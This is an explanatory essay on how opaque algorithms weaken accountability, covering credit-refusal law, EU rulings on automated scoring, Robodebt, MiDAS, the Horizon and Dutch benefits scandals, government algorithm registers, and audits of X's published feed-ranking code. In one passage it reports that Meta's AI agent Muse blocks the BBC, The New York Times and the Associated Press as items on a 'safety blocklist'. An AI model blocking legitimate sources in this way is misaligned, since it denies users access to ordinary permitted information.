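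Few applicants who are refused credit will discover that the lender gave a false reason, because a plausible wrong reason looks the same as a true one. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also limits punitive damages to $10,000 for an individual and, for a class action, to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. A lender worth $10 billion would therefore risk at most $500,000 in punitive damages in a class action, however many people it had misled. It might also have to compensate them for actual losses, but these are hard to prove. An agency that can test the lender's model is better placed to find false reasons, so it matters whether the agency is willing to do so.

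### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether this gave people a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues thought it did not, but two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have since gone further than they expected.

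The December 2023 ruling in SCHUFA (C-634/21) concerned who is accountable for a credit score. A German lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

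The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that produced the score would have no duty to explain it. An organisation that builds a scoring system can therefore be answerable for it even when another organisation sends the refusal. An agency can still argue that a lender gave its score little weight, and an outsider may find this hard to disprove.

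Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result.

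The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not use either to understand or challenge the decision. Lender B would not comply by sending a refused applicant its 31,500 questions, even though that would disclose everything. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation.

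The court ruled that a country cannot decide in advance to deny people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, as Austrian law generally had. An agency that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's. As with a protective order, someone other than the agency decides how much stays secret.

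Even so, the Austrian customer's experience shows that a right can achieve little without enforcement. An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough. The company gave her no more information, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act because it considered the earlier answers sufficient. She had to bring another case, which led to the 2025 judgment.

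### How supervisors treat models nobody can explain

Applicants receive a few reasons for a refusal, but bank examiners can ask to see the whole model. US examiners have worked from guidance on "model risk", which the main federal banking agencies replaced on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from models, including from decisions based on their output.

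The guidance covers complex statistical methods but excludes simple rules, generative AI and AI agents. Lender B's forest therefore counts as a model, but Lender A's three conditions do not. The guidance would also exclude a language model that assessed loan applications, although it could be far harder to explain than the forest. The agencies say banks should still decide what controls such systems need. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

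Banks may use models that they cannot fully explain. The people who validate a model should examine its design and assumptions, but bank regulators accept that studying its theory may be impractical for some models. They suggest "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models instead. The bank should also compare predictions with what happened, and scrutinize models more closely if they are complex or affect important decisions. If a supplier withholds its code, the bank should still learn in outline how the model works and monitor its results.

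This approach protects a bank's money better than it protects the people the bank refuses. A lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so Lender B's forest could pass the comparison with actual outcomes every year while wrongly refusing the same kind of borrower.

The new guidance also has limited force, because the agencies state that banks will not face supervisory criticism just for failing to follow it, although examiners can still act on unlawful or unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

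In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, including those that make credit decisions. Examiners may consider how serious a failure would be, how much a person oversees the system and whether anyone can explain its output. Risk depends on the consequences rather than on how advanced the technology is, so a simple program that can move money may need tighter controls than a sophisticated one that drafts memos.

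The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. Examiners can ask why nobody can explain a system, but they would need another rule to object to the system.

Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own model-risk principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. It treats being hard to explain as one factor that can make an AI model more complex and therefore in need of closer review. Like the American agencies, it does not ban opaque models.

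American supervisors have been asking more questions about AI even as they limit their formal demands. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were pressing banks about AI by June. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have a shared set of questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

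The consequences of a bad answer are less clear. In August the OCC (2026) announced changes to how it issues formal criticisms and enforcement actions, so that examiners would focus on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising banks. Concentrating on serious problems is sensible if examiners can recognise them early. With an opaque model, the first sign of a serious problem may be a small discrepancy that does not yet justify a formal criticism.

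The legal duty to explain a refusal still applies to all these systems. A bank that follows the model-risk guidance, validates its model by testing alone and satisfies its examiners still breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if it cannot accurately tell an applicant why it refused her.

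## How opacity weakens the accountability of governments

An American bank must tell an applicant why it refused her a loan. Several governments, however, have used computer output to demand money from people or prosecute them, and then expected those people to prove the output wrong. Four of the best-documented failures happened in Australia, Michigan, Britain and the Netherlands. The systems ranged from a single line of arithmetic to a machine-learning model, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much technical complexity contributed to the failures.

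### Australia's Robodebt

The Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The scheme relied on income averaging, in which a computer divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits.

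Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing. She reports this truthfully. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the rule assigns her $1,000 of income for each fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, her entitlement under the rule is only $125 a fortnight. She owes nothing, but the rule produces a debt of $425 for each of those fortnights, or $5,525 in all.

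Averaging income works for someone who earns the same amount all year. People who claim benefits for part of a year have usually had a change in income, so averaging tended to fail for the people it was applied to. A recipient who wanted to dispute the debt had to find payslips that could be five years old.

The rule was as simple as Lender A's, and officials had early warnings about it. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that the law did not allow averaging of this kind. In *royal commission blows lid on robodebt* (2023), the independent MP Andrew Wilkie recalls warning ministers and the Ombudsman as early as 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that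 level. The department could therefore cancel one person's debt after losing a case and keep sending the same letters to everyone else.

The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, with support from Victoria Legal Aid, took her case to the Federal Court and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and it agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020 (The New Daily, 2023).

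The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme produced inaccurate results and was unlawful. The commission needed 115 witnesses and over 958,000 government documents to work out how a one-line rule had survived for so long, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission criticised former prime minister Scott Morrison, among others, and recommended in a sealed chapter that authorities consider action against several people. Australia's anti-corruption commission decided in 2024 not to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

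### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a more elaborate program. From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claimants' weekly reports with the quarterly earnings employers filed, and it often spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks. If the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked because her benefits had ended. If she did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case.

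The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. Someone who had received $5,000 in disputed benefits would owe $25,000 before interest, and the agency could take it from their wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned they had been accused when the agency took their money.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff involvement and concluded that about 93% were wrong. Where staff had also taken part, about 44% of the findings were wrong. Adding a person helped, but many staff evidently accepted accusations they should have rejected.

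Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern across many cases and sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Publishing MiDAS's code would have helped the lawyers but not claimants who never saw the questionnaire. They needed the agency to reach them and prove that they had lied before it punished them.

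### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, was complex. From 1999 it connected thousands of branches to central computers, and its faults could make a branch's accounts show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office made branch managers pay for shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. It wrongly accused more than 900, according to the BBC.

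A Post Office branch manager could see a shortfall in the Horizon accounts but not its cause. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a fault that had affected about 60 branches. According to a note of the meeting, revealing the fault could affect court cases about Horizon. That autumn the Post Office put Seema Misra, a manager in Surrey, on trial for theft. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

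The law made it harder for managers like Misra to defend themselves. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer's output in an English criminal court had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that this requirement "serves no useful purpose" (Law Gazette), and Parliament repealed it. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the person who has to produce this evidence often knows the least about the technology.

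The presumption fits how computers usually perform, but prosecutors look only at accounts that show something wrong. A court needs to know how likely theft is once a shortfall has appeared, which it cannot work out from Horizon's general reliability alone. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and Horizon creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. The system is right 99.99% of the time but still produces about 62 false shortfalls a year. If managers also steal from their branches 62 times a year, half of the shortfalls that reach an investigator are false.

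The managers succeeded after more than 500 of them sued the Post Office together. As a group they formed a critical audience, which no manager could do alone, and their experts gained access to Fujitsu's error log. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. In 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds of convictions.

A public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that he also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed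 themselves as a result of what happened to them. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair, Railton, said over £1.2 billion in compensation had been paid to 9,100 people.

Consequences for individuals have come more slowly. At the end of November 2026, police said they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. The police had planned to wait for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* warns that more victims may die before the report is published.

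### Attempts to change the presumption

The government began to reconsider the presumption in January 2025 with the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

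Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that the proposal had support from several parties. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the branch managers, said that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function. Baroness Kidron asked how accused people could make their case without access to the system that produced the evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, expecting the minister to address the problem through court rules instead.

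The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The rules it made in June did not include the changes, and the presumption that a computer was working remained in place.

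The committee had a point, since courts would slow down badly if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and till worked. But Chakrabarti's version would have required proof only after a reasonable challenge. The problem Kidron raised is harder, because a defendant needs records like Fujitsu's error log to mount a challenge at all. Any new rule would therefore have to give defendants access to such records early in the case.

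The Post Office has also continued to defend Capture, the floppy-disk software that managers used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised its faults, but was now opposing the first appeal to reach the court (Parallel Parliament).

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to give childcare-benefit claims a risk score, and staff reviewed the claims with the highest scores. The authority had trained the model on past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff received no explanation of the scores, so they could not tell parents what had made their claims look suspicious.

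The model's output was not a finding of fraud, however, and much of the harm came from what officials did next. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and the authority could reclaim the entire benefit if they had not paid their full share. For example, a parent who received €8,000 but paid only €1,800 of her own €2,000 share could have to repay all €8,000. Investigators also brought many parents under suspicion without using the model, by stopping payments to everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

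When parents asked to see their files, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of hundreds of families in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not do so. The courts also offered little protection, because the highest court for benefit cases accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

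A lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and several journalists eventually exposed the scandal. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

An explanation of each score would have helped staff notice that citizenship counted against applicants. But everyone involved could understand the authority's demand for €8,000 over a €200 gap, so explaining the scores wouldn't have stopped it.

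### What disclosure could have repaired

In all four countries, an agency treated a computer's output or an official's suspicion as enough to act on. The person affected then had to disprove it with evidence she had lost or the agency held. In at least three of the cases, institutional denial mattered more than technical complexity. Robodebt's lawyers, Horizon's engineers and Palmen had all identified serious problems years before the people in charge admitted them.

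More transparency would have helped most with Horizon. If defendants had received the error log, courts might have acquitted many of them. With Robodebt, a tribunal had already received the facts, understood them and judged the method unlawful, but there was no duty to apply that judgement to everyone else with the same kind of debt.

These four cases are not a random sample, because people investigate scandals that somebody has exposed, and a fault buried in a complex model may be harder to expose than a bad average. Technical opacity could therefore cause more harm in government than the cases suggest. But they show that a government can avoid answering for a system that is not hard to understand.

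### SyRI: secrecy counts against the state

In another Dutch case, the state had to justify its system, and secrecy made that harder. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined personal data from many agencies, including data on work, taxes, benefits and debts, to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government used it in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the law that authorised it.

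The state refused to disclose SyRI's risk model and indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also assured the District Court of The Hague that the system was fairly simple. In February 2020 the court ruled that it could not check this assurance without the information the state was withholding. The law also did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they had little chance of correcting a mistake.

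Under the European Convention on Human Rights, governments must justify interfering with private life. A Dutch court held that the SyRI law was invalid because it had too few safeguards and was not transparent or verifiable enough to strike a fair balance. The state did not appeal. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin judges knew as little about how COMPAS worked as the Dutch court knew about SyRI, but the offender had to show that the secrecy had violated his rights.

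The challengers in the Dutch case won without ever seeing the SyRI model. When a government has to justify a system, it cannot benefit from withholding information about it from the court. Secrecy was only one of the law's defects, however. The law also allowed the government to combine a great deal of data without prior independent review. The ruling did not establish that SyRI was inaccurate or that governments must publish every fraud model.

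### Public registers of algorithms

People cannot challenge a system they don't know exists, and some governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use. Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024, by policy rather than by law. Each record names the organisation responsible and describes the tool's purpose, its data, how staff oversee it, and how people can appeal. This information could be more useful than source code to someone who wants to contest a decision.

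Departments were slow to publish the required records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 on the register in January 2025. A month earlier, a legal charity's freedom-of-information request, not the register, had revealed that a model for finding fraudulent benefit claims flagged some groups disproportionately.

The Netherlands launched a register of government algorithms in December 2022. In 2024 the country's Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in use or under development across central government, only 5% of which were in the register. Agencies that can choose what to list have little reason to start with their most controversial systems.

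Even complete registers might not have prevented the earlier scandals. An entry for Robodebt could truthfully have described it as comparing tax records with reported income, without mentioning the averaging. Horizon might have had no entry, because officials might not have thought of an accounting system as making decisions about people.

### Canada's register

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in the register. Each entry has fields for what the system does, who uses it, who built it, what data it draws on and whether it uses personal information. The entries show that 46 of the systems come from Microsoft and that 86% are for government employees rather than the public.

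The register is less useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision. About a quarter of the entries do not specify the system's data. Many list no risks or limits, and few cover staff training or when staff should overrule the system. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, and uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. The register has little information about what officers do with its flags. A traveller who keeps being stopped could find out that the tool exists, but not whether it had flagged her or whether an officer had to act on the flag.

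Some systems are missing from the register. It covers only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies, though some of the others may have no AI to report. The immigration department's Chinook, which summarises visa applications so that officers can process them faster, has no entry under that name. The department says that it is a Microsoft Excel-based tool, not AI. That may be accurate, but applicants care about how a tool affects their case, not how it is classified. Robodebt's averaging might also have been left out of an AI register because it didn't count as AI.

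Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied the text of the entries, not how people use them, so they cannot tell whether a journalist or lawyer has found a useful lead there. Outsiders can at least learn from a list of names what to ask about, but they then depend on freedom-of-information law or a court for the answer.

### A readable model that applicants cannot read

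Canada also requires federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems. These assessments should give more detail than a register entry. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment of one such system with what visa applicants wrote online. The system sorts applications for temporary visas by complexity. It can approve eligibility automatically in routine cases, but only an officer can refuse an application.

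The immigration department's system is transparent by the usual technical standards. It uses a decision tree, and a review by Canada's National Research Council praised its transparency. When the reviewers suggested trying more complicated models, such as random forests, the department made the choice Rudin recommends and kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

The published assessment does not give applicants that clarity. It has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a long answer, and 41 about how the department reduces that risk. It describes the process as not difficult to explain, but gives little detail about which features the tree uses or how it sorts cases. Many of the supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, are not public. Officers do not see the rules either, because the department wants them to judge each case independently. This is a sensible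 precaution against overreliance, but an officer who refuses an applicant cannot tell her how the system sorted her case.

Applicants therefore try to work out the criteria from each other's experiences. Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums and closely examined the roughly 5% about temporary visas. One writer described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover in Canada. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay but was refused for insufficient finances, and the writer asked, "Is this not enough?" Others wondered whether an American visa would speed up their applications, or compared how many months they had waited.

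Reddit users are not typical of all applicants, and people with a straightforward approval have less reason to post. The posts also cannot show that the decision tree caused any particular refusal or delay. If the department's account is correct, for example, an officer must have refused the transit visa, so the applicant would have learned nothing about the refusal from the tree even if the department had published every branch.

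The department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because the system cannot refuse anyone. That rating leaves out the harm that delays can cause. If the tree speeds up routine cases, the remaining applicants may wait longer than others, and some of those who posted were trying to arrange a job or have their parents present for a birth.

The department may have good reasons to keep some of the sorting rules secret, since a dishonest applicant could try to make a case look routine, but those reasons don't justify a vague refusal. An officer who thinks C$1,500 is too little for a four-hour layover could state how much would have been enough, a figure that the assessment's 106 questions don't provide. The applicant could then correct a mistake, supply a bank statement or challenge the figure in court.

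## How opacity weakens the accountability of platforms

Social media platforms seldom tell people that they have ranked a post low or kept it out of strangers' feeds, so the people affected often don't know that there is anything to contest. A visa applicant at least learns that an officer has refused her, but someone whose post reaches only 50 people may not know whether the platform limited its reach or showed it to people who weren't interested.

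Most large platforms keep their ranking code secret. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code since 2023, which makes it the best available test of what publishing code achieves. Its owner, Elon Musk, set a standard for judging the first release when he announced it that March, writing that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

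### How X builds a feed

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code that X published in August 2026, describes what happens when someone opens the "For You" feed. X first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, and a machine-learning model called Phoenix finds others that she may like. X then drops posts that she has already seen or whose authors she has blocked.

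For each remaining post, Phoenix makes about sixty predictions about this particular viewer, such as how likely she is to like the post, reply to it or report it. X combines the predictions into a score and keeps the top 50 posts. A final set of filters then removes posts with certain safety labels, and 35 posts reach the feed. A post from an account the viewer doesn't follow has to pass 26 extra checks at this stage, so a mistaken spam label can cut an author off from new readers without her followers noticing.

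### One report does not cancel 468 likes

X calculates the score with a simple formula:

score = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of one reaction, and wᵢ is its ranking weight, which people set to determine how much that reaction counts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights that X published in August. The table applies five of them to an imaginary post with made-up probabilities.

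| Predicted reaction | Ranking weight | Probability | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | +0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | +0.050 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 0.1% | +0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 |

The total is about 0.087. If the viewer doesn't follow the author, X multiplies it by 0.75, which leaves 0.065. X also reduces the scores of an author's second and later posts so that one person doesn't fill the feed.

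The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this viewer will react in that way. Many readers instead divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, but the formula does not count likes or reports. A report is very unlikely. In the table, the chance of a report would have to rise from 0.005% to about 0.02% to cancel the 10% chance of a like.

X's engineers added an explanation to the code the day after they released it. They wrote that the weight of a report has to be so large because a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, reports would subtract less than half as much from the average score as likes add. Nobody could have worked this out from the weights alone, so people misread even a correct and complete list of them until X explained how rare reports are.

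An actual report can still matter indirectly. It may teach Phoenix to expect reports from similar viewers, or affect moderation systems outside the formula.

The numbers also go out of date quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user, Mick, reports that by early December 2026 X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and changed that of "not interested" in several steps from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight of a report was still −234, so even the mistaken calculation would now give 331 likes. An author who wants to know why a post failed in September needs the weights that applied then.

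### What each release contained

X has released two separate collections of code, which people often confuse. It released the first in March 2023 and made a large update to it in September 2025. It released the second, which it had rewritten almost from scratch, in January 2026.

| Release | Main contents | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the feed's code, with ranking weights in an accompanying document | Trained models and data |
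| September 2025 | Code that uses X's language model, Grok, to label posts | Trained models, Grok's instructions, the ranking weights in use |
| January 2026 | Rewritten code built around a new neural network | The trained network and the ranking weights |
| May 2026 | A small demonstration version of the network, and code for placing advertisements | The live network and the ranking weights |
| August 2026 | Ranking weights, visibility filters, and the code that trains and runs the network | The live network's parameters, Grok's instructions, some thresholds |

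X has been inconsistent in what it discloses about its algorithm. In 2023 it disclosed that a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X withheld the equivalent numbers in January 2026 "for security reasons". X then published them in August. Musk promised in January to update the code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, but the next major release came in May.

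The August release is by far the most informative, but it omits the parameters of the live Phoenix model. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blogger's reading of the code on the day after its release, found only a small demonstration model of about three gigabytes. X's documentation says that the live model has more layers, but not how many. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the same code, also lists the live model's parameters as missing, along with several severity thresholds that X had replaced with 9.99.

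X published about sixty ranking weights, which determine how Phoenix's predictions combine into a post's score, but the predictions themselves depend on Phoenix's parameters. If Phoenix gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a similar post 2%, the published weights show how much that difference lowers the second post's score, but not why the predictions differ.

### How a readable rule disappeared into a model

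X's paid badge shows what changed as the company relied more on learned models. Twitter once gave a blue checkmark to accounts it had confirmed were authentic and notable. Under Musk, anyone can get one by paying for a subscription. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, tracked the badge through successive versions of the code.

In 2023 X's ranking code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone able to read the code could see exactly how much a subscription raised a post's score. By 2025 X no longer used this rule. Its ranking model instead received the author's badge as an input, which could raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect. The release does not show which, so readers cannot tell whether X stopped favouring subscribers or the model favours them as much as before.

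X presents this kind of change as progress. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X wrote in its documentation for the new system that engineers had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (rules of thumb). The new system may well predict people's reactions better, but when engineers replace a rule with a model, they also remove something an outsider could have read and objected to.

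Publishing the live parameters would let outsiders run the same post through the model twice, with and without the badge, and compare the scores, though it would not restore the rule. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers ask X for this comparison.

### Auditing 615,000 lines of code

Bekavac and Mayer's main contribution is a systematic audit of the 2025 code. Because its roughly 615,000 lines are too many to read from beginning to end, they started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They used AI to find references across files and checked the results themselves. They sorted the components into four classes.

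| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and the values it uses | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The reduction for posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III | Only that the code requests a result from another system | Grok's labels for each post |
| IV | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

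To see what this means for one post, they traced how X would score a subscriber's reply for someone who doesn't follow him. They could confirm that the reply had to be less than 48 hours old. They could see that an outside model made 15 predictions about it, but not how it made them. The code then multiplied the reply's score by a default factor of 0.75 twice, reducing it to about 56% of the original, though X can override both factors in the live system. Grok's filters, if X had switched them on, would also remove the reply if Grok classified it as spam, but the release doesn't define spam.

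Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code that runs depends on something missing from the release. One is the set of 30 ranking weights, which the published code all sets to zero, so running it unchanged would give every post a score of zero. Other gaps include the ranking models, the instructions given to Grok and the switches that determine whether Grok's labels have any effect. The missing pieces decide which posts people see and in what order, while the parts outsiders can check fully, such as the age limit, are mostly minor.

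Even a clearly worded label may not mean what a reader expects. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, which blocks certain websites and describes them as on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the BBC, The New York Times and the Associated Press.

One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for measurement and does not affect recommendations, and the audit found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can log how many left- and right-leaning posts each viewer has received. The logging is off by default, and outsiders cannot see whether X has turned it on or which other systems use the records.

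X also left old code in place. The audit found 36 references to settings that no longer exist, all in parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 feed does not use. Some relate to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A hurried reader could have accused X of running a filter it had abandoned, and X could easily have rebutted the charge.

The 2026 code, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine, includes the ranking weights they were missing but not the trained model or Grok's instructions. Outsiders also cannot confirm that any published version is the one X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to release all of X's code and to let third parties check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would add more than another large release, because the reviewers would have access to the live system, which the public cannot download.

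### A pretence of transparency?

Critics have dismissed X's code releases from the start. *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’* (Robison, 2023) reports their complaint that the first release lacked the data needed to understand it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the January 2026 release gave "a pretense" of transparency because it suggested that outsiders could use it for oversight when they could not.

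Thickstun is right by Musk's original standard, because nobody can use the published code to work out what a particular person will see. An empty release may even do harm if it leads lawmakers to think that a platform is already open to scrutiny.

Outsiders have learned useful things from X's published code by asking narrow questions. The Onyx reading of the August release found that X's check for coordinated reply spam does not run on replies to posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation and from those with grey badges, which X gives to governments and officials. X's announcement did not mention these exemptions, but outsiders could find them without access to a neural network. The exemptions may be sensible, since spammers prefer large audiences, but someone at X chose them and can be asked to justify them.

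Amnesty International (2025) used the public code to examine X's role in the racist riots that followed a stabbing attack in England in 2024. It concluded that the ranking system favoured posts likely to provoke strong reactions, without adequate safeguards against the harm they could cause. That code dated from 2023, so it was better evidence of how X had designed the system than of what the system did during the riots.

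Li and Gao (2026) make the most ambitious use so far of X's formula in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. They argue that the formula's structure helps unreliable sources, whatever the weights are. The formula adds up the weighted chances of each reaction, so a high chance of one can make up for the lack of another. Under the 2023 weights, a post with a 27% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores the same as a post with a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a like (27% × 0.5 = 1% × 13.5).

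Li and Gao treat likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotations as slower ones that take some thought. Among posts with the same total number of reactions in their 2024 US election collection, replies made up 33.0% of the reactions to posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% of those to posts linking to high-credibility sites. If a score simply adds up reactions, likes and reposts can make up for the smaller share of replies.

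They then rebuilt the ranking system and simulated how posts would spread under different formulas. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. In the simulation, adding a gate that lowers a post's score unless the system predicts enough replies and quotations moved attention away from low-credibility posts without reducing overall engagement. This result held up in 46 further checks.

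The simulation only approximates X, and Li and Gao had to train their own model to replace the one X withheld. Replies are also a rough measure of thought, since a reply can be an insult, and people could get past the gate by replying to each other. Still, the study identified a questionable design choice and proposed an alternative without X's trained model. X has kept the additive formula in its 2026 system, so a regulator or journalist could reasonably ask whether it has tested such a gate.

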